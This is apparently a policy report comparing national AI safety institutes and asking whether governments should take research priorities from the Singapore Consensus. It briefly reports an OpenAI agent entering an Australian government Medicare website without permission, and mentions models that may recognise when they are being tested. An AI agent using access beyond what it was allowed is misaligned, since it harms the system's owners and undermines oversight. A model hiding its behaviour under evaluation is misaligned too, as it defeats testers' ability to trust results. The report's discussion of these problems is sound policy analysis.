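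Several of the smaller projects are closer to the technical work in the Singapore Consensus. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten. Gauthier Gidel of Mila is automating the search for attacks that get past a model's safeguards. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto wants to extract formal rules for AI agents from documents such as training manuals. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report that guided the choice of topics, is working on an agent monitor that examines the hidden reasons behind a model's output.

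The alignment round includes a project on one of the hardest problems in verification. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will study failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who sends 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, yet a service that handles 100 million requests a day would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. The project fits the Consensus well, but the British institute wrote the call for the Alignment Project, so the match reflects British priorities as much as Canadian ones.

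### A Canadian call that cites the Report

CIFAR opened the second round of Catalyst grants in October 2025, for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars. The call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), covers the risks of advanced AI and their social, legal and economic implications, as outlined in the Report.

The Report had less influence on how reviewers scored the proposals. Potential benefit to society counted for 35% of the score and originality for 25%. The applicants' record, the project's feasibility and the mix of disciplines made up the rest. Applicants had to explain how their project served the institute's own priorities, which include synthetic content and alignment, but didn't have to name a gap in the Report that the project would fill. Proposals on almost any of the Report's risks could therefore qualify, and reviewers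 chose among them using Canadian criteria.

The call doesn't mention the Singapore Consensus, whose first edition was already out. The Consensus excludes policy research, so it would have been an awkward basis for a call on institutions, law and public opinion.

*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight winners. One team will work with Indigenous communities on their own rules for AI, and another will study how to certify AI for professional roles in fields such as health care and finance. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will run a survey experiment on political persuasion with a nationally representative sample of voters. They will compare people who talk to a chatbot once with people who talk to it repeatedly, and test whether it persuades more people when it adapts to their earlier conversations.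 Previous studies found that a single conversation can change beliefs, but most chatbot users return for more conversations.

Canada passes the first test of anchoring for the Report. Its topics also match the Report well, though most safety programmes' topics would. The evidence on the third test is stronger than a citation, because Lowey described the Report's role in February 2025, while the programme was still collecting its first proposals. But the government had committed the $27 million before the first full edition came out in January 2025, so that edition could have affected only how CIFAR divided the money. Comparing the programme's topics with a draft list from 2024 would show how much the edition changed them.

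More recent funding has had other causes. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 includes $50 million to expand the institute's capabilities, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy*. It is unclear whether this is in addition to the $50 million from 2024. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that in December the government gave the institute $2 million for cyber defence research, days after disclosing an AI-enabled attack on its own systems. The attack is a more likely cause of that funding than any expert statement, although the government had already made cybersecurity a priority for the institute in 2024.

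### The network's agenda on AI-made content

Canada and Australia also led the writing of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Nine members of the network, including Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, support the agenda and plan to use it as a reference when they set their priorities. The United States belongs to the network but isn't among the nine, and India isn't a member. The agenda is not binding, but it has stronger official endorsement than the Singapore Consensus.

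The agenda has four areas, which the network chose not to rank:

- safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content
- tests of watermarks and other ways to show where content came from
- the effects on society of synthetic content and of these methods
- new methods, such as better detection tools

Because of their languages, Canada, Japan and South Korea have reasons to care about two problems in detecting AI-generated text that a purely English-speaking country would not. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and existing watermarks don't survive translation because it replaces those words. Early research also suggests that detection tools are more likely to mistake an essay for AI writing if the writer learned English as a second language.

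CIFAR's October 2025 call links to this agenda and repeats two of its questions almost word for word: how synthetic content is spreading and affecting society, and how people use the methods that reveal where it came from. This is unusually direct evidence that an international agenda shaped a national call. But Canada helped write the agenda, so Canadian officials may simply have reused their own questions.

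### Japan

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body. According to Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), its roles are to support the government by working on evaluation methods and standards, and to act as a hub for companies and universities. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists evaluation methods and guides first among its key activities. The institute's budget is unclear.

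The Japan AI Safety Institute's main publication is the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (*AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, 2024), which is for companies that build or offer AI systems. It covers what to test for, who should test and when, and which methods to use. For example, a bank planning to launch a chatbot could use the guide to decide which risks to check and whether to bring in outside testers. The institute revised it in July 2026 to cover AI agents.

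The Japan AI Safety Institute's named sources for the guide include Japan's own guidelines for AI businesses, two NIST documents on managing AI risks and a Singaporean catalogue of evaluations for language models. The institute also refers to Britain's 2023 plan when defining AI safety. All of these documents came from governments or their agencies.

The guide first came out in September 2024, seven months before the scientists met in Singapore, so the Consensus can't have influenced the original. It may have influenced the revision, which appeared in the same month as the second edition of the Consensus and the companion report on agents. Staff of the Japanese institute had also contributed to the first edition of the Consensus. But the institute says it revised the guide because of the spread of AI agents, which would be enough to explain the change.

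Japanese companies have a more visible influence. Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes a task force on evaluation tools and facilities, whose members include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft. In the 2025 financial year, the task force identified problems with the existing tools and discussed what to add. Companies that must test their own products will probably ask for tools they can use soon and be less interested in research on loss of control.

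The state also pays for safety research outside the institute. NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial technology, ran a project with a national laboratory, two companies and the University of the Ryukyus. According to PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), the results include quality management for multimodal AI (systems that handle images or sound as well as text), a practical guide for generative AI, and safety tests for uses in health care and daily life. The work fits the Consensus's chapter on risk assessment, but it is closer to industrial quality control than to research on misuse or on models that can detect when they are being tested.

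### South Korea

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. Officials had first visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study what such institutes do, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists three sections: policy and international collaboration, safety frameworks and evaluation, and research.

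Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that ETRI had sent eight people to South Korea's AI safety institute, which planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. Kim said the institute was not a regulator and would try to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles for Korean companies, including abroad. That goal is a good reason to work on testing, since a company can sell more easily overseas if foreign customers trust its test results.

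On its recruitment page, *AISI Career*, the Korea AI Safety Institute presents its work as following from the Seoul Declaration, which leaders adopted at the 2024 summit. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for the institute, according to the OECD. The declaration and the act explain why South Korea has an institute but leave it much freedom over what to study.

The best evidence of how the institute is using that freedom is an interview Kim gave in October 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He said safety institutes were turning from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use. He also said his own institute would have "sharply increased funding" in 2026, which it planned to spend on testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company. The size of the increase is unclear.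 Kim's emphasis on misuse matches the 2026 Consensus, but he gave the interview nine months before that edition came out, so the institute and the scientists were probably responding to the same attacks.

South Korea's main research output on AI testing is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international technical standard that gives an overview of how to test AI systems. A team at ETRI led the work, which took more than five years. The team must have started well before the safety institute opened, so the standard is better evidence of ETRI's expertise than of the institute's agenda. The institute's own work includes tests of AI agents with Singapore. It is unknown whether the Consensus changed any Korean spending.

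### India

India's institute is a network of organisations, not a central laboratory. The government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, provides the hub, and universities, companies and other partners take on projects. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser announced that the research would use Indian datasets and take account of the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. IndiaAI also wants the institute to find approaches to safety relevant to the developing world.

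There are sound technical reasons for this. A bias test written in the United States might check for racial prejudice but miss caste prejudice. A tool that detects fake English speech might fail on Tamil. Indian researchers are well placed to find such failures, and foreign developers may have little commercial reason to look for them.

The first call for projects produced eight winners. The government told parliament that their themes included reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining AI decisions, auditing algorithms and machine unlearning (Rajya Sabha, 2024). In a second call, which opened on 10 December 2024, IndiaAI sought tools and standards suited to India's diversity and received more than 400 proposals. A committee helped to evaluate them, and the government chose five (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The success rate was little more than 1%, compared with about 7% for Britain's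 Alignment Project, so India could probably have funded many more good projects.

ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Selects 5 Projects To Advance Safe And Trusted AI In Country* (2025) reports that the five projects cover deepfake detection, forensic analysis, bias and the evaluation of generative AI. One of them, according to The Mainstream, is Saakshya, which combines several AI agents with a system that retrieves relevant information to help detect deepfakes. These subjects are commonly researched around the world, and the programme is specific to India mostly in its data and the people the tools are for. It is unclear how much of the work covers Indian languages or how much money each project received.

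India justified both calls by its own needs. Both opened before April 2025, so the published Consensus can't have influenced their themes. It could have affected the choice of the five winners, which the government announced in October 2025, but there is no sign that it did. The Indian project on unlearning may have a different purpose from the unlearning work that the Consensus recommends, because researchers use the technique to remove personal data as well as dangerous knowledge. India's next call will be a fairer test of the Consensus's influence, since an official from the country's technology ministry contributed to the 2026 edition.

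### Australia

Australia became a founding member of the network of institutes a year before it announced its own institute. The government announced it on 25 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), and released the National AI Plan in early December. Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025) reported that the institute would receive A$29.9 million (US$19.8 million) and start in early 2026. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and its job is to monitor, test and share information on AI's capabilities, risks and harms.

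Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, criticised the plan as little more than "a single dot point" after the government dropped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. But by late May the institute had a partnership with its British counterpart. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* lists shared information on frontier models, joint research and possible staff exchanges. The partnership gives Australia access to the findings of a much larger institute and will probably make Australian priorities more like British ones.

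The institute doesn't appear to have published its own research agenda. The nearest Australian document is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which presented the network's agenda on that subject in July, four months before the government announced the institute. Australia therefore has no programme of its own to compare with the Singapore Consensus, and it is too early to apply the second and third tests.

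A security breach may now set Australia's agenda. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government website for Medicare statistics without permission, and the company didn't tell the authorities until September. In November the government announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies. The planned law would require developers to report security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. The institute is to give the regulator technical expertise, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026). If the law passes, the institute, like the EU's AI Office, will need tests that hold up when a company challenges them.

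### How the five compare

| Country | Host | Money | Main themes | Cited basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Innovation ministry, with CIFAR and the National Research Council | C$50 million over five years, including C$27 million for CIFAR; C$50 million in the 2026 strategy, which may overlap | Synthetic content, alignment, agents, social effects of AI | Bletchley Declaration; International AI Safety Report; the network's agenda on synthetic content |
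| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Evaluation guides and tools, quality management | Japanese business guidelines; American, British and Singaporean government documents |
| South Korea | ETRI | Unclear; a sharp increase planned for 2026 | Testing, safety frameworks, misuse | Seoul Declaration |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Unclear | Deepfakes, bias, privacy, audits, unlearning | India's own needs and the aims of the IndiaAI Mission |
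| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | Monitoring and testing; synthetic content | The network's agenda on synthetic content, which predates the institute |

All five countries work on evaluation, and AI-generated content is a priority in at least Canada, India and Australia. Both subjects suit a country without a frontier developer, because a university can build a deepfake detector or a local-language test without training a frontier model. Voters also already know what deepfakes are. Canada, Japan and South Korea also share a newer concern about AI agents.

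The local priorities mostly concern people foreign developers may overlook, such as Indigenous communities and speakers of minority dialects in Canada, or speakers of India's many languages. The Consensus supports testing in many languages, but a government can't use it to decide which communities' problems to study first.

Canada, Japan and South Korea specialise in what they already did well. Canada gives grants to its strong universities, including for social science. Japan turns government guidance into practical advice for companies, and South Korea's institute is part of a laboratory with long experience of technical standards. This division of labour looks mostly unplanned, except for the joint work on synthetic content and Canada's share of the Alignment Project.

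The Singapore Consensus is missing from the last column, though longer planning documents in some of these countries may cite it. Apart from Canada, the countries rely mainly on government texts, which officials may find easier to defend than a list by scientists who represent only themselves. The largest gap in topics is the safety of open-weight models, which the 2026 Consensus calls critical but none of the five countries treats as a main theme. India's work on unlearning may help. The network's agenda includes research on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, so Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could fund such work under an agenda they already support.

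## Should a government take its research priorities from an international consensus?

A government with few AI specialists has good reason to start from an international consensus list of research problems, because the list will include problems its own officials would miss. It has much less reason to use the list to divide its budget, because the good a grant does depends partly on how much others already spend on the same problem, which a list of problems doesn't show.

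### What a government gains

Few people know the whole field, so a ministry with three advisers can't expect to have informed opinions on most of it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical safety research into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate the ones they knew. The 53 people who answered rated about five areas each, probably in part because they lacked time. Consulting widely is also hard work. The survey took more than ten weeks, and only about one in ten of the 515 people invited took part. The Singapore Consensus gives any government the combined opinions of over 100 contributors free of charge.

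A consensus can also make a programme more credible with scientists. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that a consensus should come from a process that is open to scientists, grounded in evidence and free of coercion. If a funding call is based on a consensus reached this way, applicants have less reason to suspect that a minister chose the topics to please a local company.

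A document that few voters have heard of is less likely to persuade them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, owes much of its political weight to governments' involvement. Representatives of 195 states approve its summary for policymakers line by line, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). Scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence, according to Bommasani. No government approved the Singapore Consensus in this way, so a minister who cites it can claim the support of scientists but not of other states. The IPCC reviews evidence and doesn't set a research agenda, so it is more like the International AI Safety Report than the Singapore Consensus.

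In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore officials wrote that they hoped the Consensus would give Southeast Asian governments a common language for research and regulation. The 2026 edition's glossary, for example, distinguishes verification from "validation", which means checking that the specification and the system meet people's needs. If a Vietnamese laboratory reports that it has validated a medical chatbot, a Thai hospital that wants to rely on the result has to know whether the laboratory checked the chatbot against patients' needs or only against its specification. Smaller states gain most from shared terms, because they will use more foreign research than they produce. They can also adopt the terms without adopting the Consensus's research priorities.

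### Does a shared list prevent duplication?

A list of research priorities does little by itself to stop two governments from paying for the same work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, where they pursue it jointly. A consensus statement achieves coordination at most, so two governments that read it might both fund the same test for the same flaw.

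Collaboration lets states share costs that none could easily bear alone, as they do on the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. But collaboration needs a further agreement on who pays for what, and it doesn't guarantee efficiency. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private companies are on track to overtake it.

The COVID-19 pandemic offers more direct evidence about shared research priorities. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) and GloPID-R, a network of research funders, produced a roadmap that drew on more than 400 experts. GloPID-R's *Lessons learnt from developing and applying research priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* calls the roadmap instrumental in setting the research agenda, but this is not an independent judgement because GloPID-R helped convene the meeting that led to the roadmap. *Living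 mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* also credits the roadmap with influencing where money went.

The same review reports that researchers still duplicated one another's work. Poor design and coordination made many clinical trials inefficient and limited their practical use. The pandemic shows that a list of priorities can direct funding without preventing waste, although it was a severe test because funders had to act within weeks. AI safety funders would also need something like a public register of the projects each is about to support.

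Secrecy will make some duplication unavoidable. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint tests of whether AI models can help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could expose sensitive information to a rival. Yet the specialists who answered O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated such tests the second most promising of the areas ranked. Several governments will therefore probably have to pay separately for some of the most valuable research.

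### Is the list itself biased?

Groups that must reach consensus tend to focus on what they can measure. Bommasani acknowledges earlier scholars' criticism that the IPCC does this. Its reports concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, where agreement is possible, and this can draw attention away from extreme outcomes. Pouget and colleagues mention a related accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The problem could be worse for AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

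One remedy is to publish the disagreement. The IPCC ties its terms for uncertainty to fixed ranges of probability and attaches comments from dissenting authors and reviewers to its reports. The interim International AI Safety Report of 2024 included a short dissent from Ireland's representative, who found the report's tone too negative. Another remedy, which Bommasani also proposes, is to seek agreement on how to measure a risk that people judge differently. For example, experts disagree about how dangerous open-weight models are, but they largely agree on measuring the danger that openness adds to what already exists.

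The Singapore Consensus covers extreme risks, including loss of control, but a subtler bias may remain. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the five areas on which specialists agreed most all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection, and they disagreed most about how to build safety mechanisms. Four of those five areas were also among the 15 most promising, so agreement did not indicate a poor topic. But a government that funded only what everyone supports would learn a lot about how dangerous AI systems are and less about how to make them safe.

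A global list can also omit local harms. *Funding and COVID-19 research priorities* reports that African researchers consulted by the African Academy of Sciences broadly agreed with the WHO's COVID-19 priorities but identified important local ones that the WHO had left out. A later study that focused especially on poorer countries found more gaps. In AI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a 2026 exercise in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested applications for data leaks in English and regional languages and found inadequate protection across languages. The Consensus leaves governments to decide which languages to test first.

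The African case also offers the best reply to this objection. The researchers added to the WHO's list rather than rejecting it, and a government can do the same with the Consensus, but it then has to make sure the additions get funded. *Funding and COVID-19 research in Africa* describes a useful check, in which researchers compared funded projects with both the WHO's priorities and those of poorer countries. An AI funder could compare its grants with the Consensus and the government's additions in the same way.

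### Can a yearly list keep up?

Even a quick consultation soon goes out of date. O'Brien and colleagues closed their survey in March 2025 and published it in May. By then, models such as DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, had raised problems that the survey didn't cover. A list that scientists revise once a year will often miss such changes.

A delay of a few months in updating the consensus does little harm to grant programmes if its headings are broad. Britain's midtraining study took over a year from call to publication, which is longer than an annual revision cycle. Australia learned of its Medicare breach after the second edition of the Consensus came out, but that edition already covered the monitoring of agents and incident reports. Sudden events matter more to a safety institute's own testers, who can change their work within weeks. A government can also hold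 back part of its budget for such events.

The IPCC is far slower, taking five to seven years per cycle. Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single process can be fast, scientifically independent and politically inclusive. They recommend an annual report on the most advanced AI by independent scientists, alongside a slower UN report that governments help write. The UN launched a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it must report every year, according to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*.

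Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it. A ministry with several lists of priorities to choose from would get more current advice, but it could also cite whichever one supported the programme it had already planned.

### Should developers help to write it?

AI companies have an interest in what the list contains. They gain if public money pays for research they would otherwise have to fund, and they may lose if it pays for research that embarrasses them. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a company whose model must meet a regulatory standard. The company may want to understate what the model can do, so it has a reason to invest too little in finding hidden abilities.

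Pouget and colleagues observe that the companies hold much of the most recent information about advanced systems, so leaving them out would mean losing some of it. Bommasani thinks organisers can manage the companies' conflicts of interest much as scientific conferences do when they choose reviewers. The IPCC requires experts to declare their interests at the start.

Declarations of interest disclose a bias but don't remove it. It is reassuring that the Consensus includes research on hidden abilities despite the presence of company employees, but readers can't tell what else the companies may have softened. A government can protect itself by starting with the listed research that developers have least reason to fund.

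### Where does the next dollar do most good?

A list of priorities that many governments read could lead them all to fund the same problems. O'Brien and colleagues argue that crowding can also happen without a ranking, because funders may follow the most visible laboratories and neglect less publicised work that would achieve more. A ranking might correct that, but if every government then funded the top item, that item would become crowded instead.

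The harm from crowding depends on how quickly the benefits of extra money diminish. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns in a research field are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the money adds the same benefit. Going from $5 million to $10 million would then achieve as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This happens because researchers tend to do the cheapest and most valuable projects first. He points to American drug development, where spending has grown exponentially while new drug approvals have risen roughly in a straight line, though he accepts that other causes may contribute.

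This example uses invented figures and assumes that the value of research on a problem equals the problem's importance multiplied by the natural logarithm of the money spent on it. A government has US$10 million to spend on either a priority it shares with other countries or a local one.

| | Shared priority | Local priority |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 10 | 2 |
| Money already spent | US$200 million | US$5 million |
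| Value added by a further US$10 million | 10 × ln(210/200) = 0.49 | 2 × ln(15/5) = 2.20 |

The local problem is only a fifth as important, but the money does about 4.5 times as much good there. If the shared problem's funding stays the same, extra money does more good locally until the local problem has $40 million, when its funding, like its importance, is a fifth of the shared problem's. If ten governments instead gave $10 million each to the shared problem, the last would add only 0.34.

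A list of important problems isn't enough to show a government where additional funding would do the most good. The government also needs to know what others are spending, and some countries, such as Singapore and China, don't fully disclose this.

The survey comes closer to an answer than the Consensus does. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a further $10 million over two years would bring significant progress in each area, then multiplied that score by the area's importance. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, but its rank is based on three ratings of importance and four of likely progress. The survey also defined importance by harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, a threshold that many local harms would not reach.

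### When the example fails

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of research rises with the logarithm of spending, which means the value of an extra dollar halves each time total spending doubles. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithm implies early in a field's life and lower near its end, and he cites a study that found a square root fitted young fields better. If value rises with the square root of spending, an extra dollar loses only about 29% of its value with each doubling. The same $10 million then adds nearly as much to the local priority (3.3) as to the shared one (3.5).

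The answer reverses if returns diminish still more slowly. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. For GiveWell, which recommends charities, it used a curve on which an extra dollar loses about 23% of its value each time funding doubles. On that curve, the shared priority scores higher, 13.6 to 8.6. (Scores are comparable only within each curve.) The case for a neglected local problem is therefore stronger the faster the easy projects run out.

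The example also assumes that any sum buys some progress, but some projects have a minimum size. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, controlling access to AI systems and securing their interfaces scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance, but only 2.75 for the progress that $10 million would bring. If the local project cannot produce anything without a $20 million laboratory, spending $10 million on it achieves nothing. The government would do better to contribute to a shared project that already has a laboratory, or to find a partner for its own.

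Other research is useful only if many countries take part. A protocol for identifying AI agents is of little use if only one country adopts it, because agents work across borders. Each new member makes the protocol more useful to the others, so returns may rise with participation for a while. Protocols are also one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider best suited to cooperation between rivals. A consensus is especially valuable for this kind of research because it shows each government which projects others are likely to support. Before a government pays for such work, it should find out how many others have promised to take part.

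## What keeps smaller states from shaping the global research agenda?

Smaller states have little say over AI safety research mainly because they employ few specialists, and those specialists can't test the most capable models before release. The staff shortage may also partly explain these states' more visible absence from drafting committees.

### Few specialists

To influence a research agenda, a government needs someone who can read the draft, notice what is missing and argue for it with evidence. Very small states have few such people. GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, an opinion piece about small island states, puts the technical staff of their data protection authorities at one to five, compared with hundreds in Europe. These staff work mainly on privacy, so AI safety research is at most a side task for them.

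Taking part requires about the same amount of staff time from every country, so it uses a larger share of what the smallest countries have. Suppose, for illustration, that following the research, commenting on the draft of the Singapore Consensus and attending the meeting take six weeks of one person's time. An authority with three technical staff, each working 46 weeks a year, would give up over 4% of its technical staff time, compared with less than 0.1% for an authority with 200. In the smaller authority, the person who flies to Singapore may also be the only one who can deal with a data breach at home.

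Emigration probably makes the shortage worse. Most jobs in safety research are at frontier developers, or at universities and institutes in a few countries. A computer science graduate from Lesotho who wants to study the control of AI agents will find most of her potential supervisors and employers abroad. If she leaves, her government can still ask her for advice, but she won't work on its problems full-time. There appear to be no figures on how many safety researchers leave smaller states, so the size of this effect is unknown.

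Richer small countries are trying to solve this problem by training more people. Singapore aims to triple its pool of AI talent to 15,000, according to RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. Few of those people will work on safety, but Singapore's safety institute will be able to recruit from among them.

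### Computing power

RSIS lists computing power and chips among the resources concentrated in major powers. How much this matters depends on the experiment. A university might, for example, train three copies of a model to compare safeguards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text (a word or part of a word), and about 20 tokens per parameter. Training one copy with N parameters therefore takes about 120 × N² calculations. The table assumes that a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs US$2 an hour.

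| Parameters | Calculations per copy | Cost of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | US$500 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | US$50,000 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | US$5 million |

These figures exclude salaries and failed runs, but they show that almost any university could afford the smallest experiment, while few in smaller states could afford the largest. Researchers who can afford only small models will find it harder to persuade others that their results matter for frontier systems.

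A country with a small population can still have a large computer. RSIS counts Switzerland's Alps and Finland's LUMI among the world's most powerful supercomputers, though both countries are too rich to be smaller states in the sense used here. Donated hardware alone wouldn't be enough, since a computing cluster also needs engineers to run it. The UN Development Programme's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) makes the broader point that availability and access do not amount to adoption.

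### Access to frontier models

Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, but the best tests need the developer's permission. An ordinary customer sees a model only after release and can't switch off its safeguards, whereas the American testing centre often receives versions with weaker safeguards or none. Even Singapore gets no priority access to Anthropic's models before release, and states such as Fiji are unlikely to get it either.

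Testers with good access are also more likely to find new problems, which then become research priorities. Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, became part of the case for studying evaluation awareness. A researcher in Accra who suspected that the next model could recognise tests would have to wait until its public release to check.

Open-weight models are a partial substitute for the best closed models but trail them by months, so researchers who depend on open-weight models will often confirm a problem someone else has already identified. The delay matters much less for research on open-weight models themselves, such as testing how easily a user can remove their safeguards.

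### Who sits on the committee

Judging by their affiliations, all 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus work in four countries. The eight planners of the 2025 edition came from the same four.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Affiliations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 5 | Tsinghua University (two), Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Concordia AI |
| United States | 3 | 4 | UC Berkeley (two), Future of Life Institute, Frontier Model Forum |
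| Singapore | 1 | 3 | National University of Singapore, Nanyang Technological University, IMDA |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | Mila (two) |

None of the six seats added to the committee went to a new country. Bengio and colleagues name the members' organisations but not their countries, and three of these organisations work across borders: Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Leaving these three out doesn't change the result, because the other 11 members come from the same four countries. Max Tegmark represents the Future of Life Institute on the 2026 committee, but Song and colleagues listed him under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so he counts as American either way.

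The wider lists of contributors draw on more places. The 2026 list includes people from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, Digital Futures Lab in India, and UNDP. The 2025 list includes the director of a French-Chilean AI centre and a researcher from Australia's national science agency. But neither list shows anyone working for a government in Africa, Latin America or the Pacific islands, even though Kenya is a founding member of the network of safety institutes. Ten of the people named in 2026, counting the committee, the writers and the secretariat, are from IMDA, the Singaporean agency.

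Counting people by affiliation can't show where they come from. Stuart Russell is British but counts as American because he teaches at Berkeley, and the graduate from Lesotho would be missed in the same way. The count also doesn't show what anyone argued for. A Canadian member could have pressed for tests in African languages while an official from a small country said nothing.

It is also unclear whether the organisers invited more governments but were told that nobody could come. If so, the obstacle is a shortage of staff. Otherwise it is the lack of an invitation, which the organisers could fix by inviting more governments and paying for their travel.

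### Tests built for English

A failure that English-only tests miss is hard to get onto a research agenda because nobody has measured it. Even a multilingual test can hide the problem if it reports only an average. Suppose 2% of the questions are in small languages, and the model gives unsafe answers to 30% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 1.58%, which looks little worse than 1%. Developers would have to publish results by language for anyone to notice the difference.

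Some of these failures are also hard to detect. UNDP's *Closing the AI equity gap* describes online marketplaces where automated keyword filters block sellers' listings and sellers may be able to appeal only in English or through unreliable translation software. It adds that once a filter has hidden content, even the developers rarely see it again, so they have little chance to correct the mistake. These examples concern content filters, not frontier models, but a chatbot that wrongly refuses medical questions in Samoan could go unnoticed in the same way, because people who get no useful answer may stop asking.

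Smaller states also have native speakers whom large laboratories lack, and these speakers can write test questions in their own languages without a supercomputer or special access. Singapore's data-leak tests with other Asia-Pacific countries produced the kind of result that can persuade scientists elsewhere. The main limit on such work is the number of people available to do it.

### Systems made abroad

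Smaller states mostly buy AI systems from foreign companies, which limits what they can learn about failures because the companies hold the records and may have little reason to share them. Australia waited months to hear about its Medicare breach, and a country with a smaller market has even less leverage. GovInsider gives the example of a minister who must choose between a foreign company's secret cyclone-prediction model and no early-warning system. The minister will buy the model even if no one can inspect it.

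Smaller states also worry about relying on foreign suppliers of AI. In the RSIS commentary, an AI developer in Southeast Asia asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Participants at a workshop in Samoa asked how the country could keep ownership of its digital technologies and AI, according to the Samoa Observer's *UNDP warns that AI could widen inequalities*. The Singapore Consensus offers little help with such questions because it excludes policy research, so some of smaller states' biggest concerns are off the agenda before drafting begins.

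The best evidence on how these governments deal with AI comes from UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026), which draws on workshops, stakeholder sessions and visits in eleven countries and territories through UNDP's AI trust and safety programme. The report doesn't rank governments or propose a single model of regulation. Its central finding is that many of the most consequential decisions about AI are made outside policy documents, in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates. Civil servants also make some of these decisions informally, without clear guidance or anyone to approve them.

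UNDP reported in September that participants in Trinidad and Tobago saw procurement as a way to govern AI without waiting for a law. A ministry can put conditions in a contract and question the supplier before signing. UNDP also found that several institutions share oversight of AI there, which makes coordination harder. Sharing oversight would also make it harder to decide who should represent the country at a meeting of scientists.

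UNDP's method can show that such decisions happen but not how common they are. The organisation also helps governments build the kind of institutions it recommends, so it isn't disinterested. Still, the finding is plausible, because a purchasing officer who accepts a chatbot with automatic updates has agreed to run models that nobody in her government has tested, whatever the national AI strategy requires.

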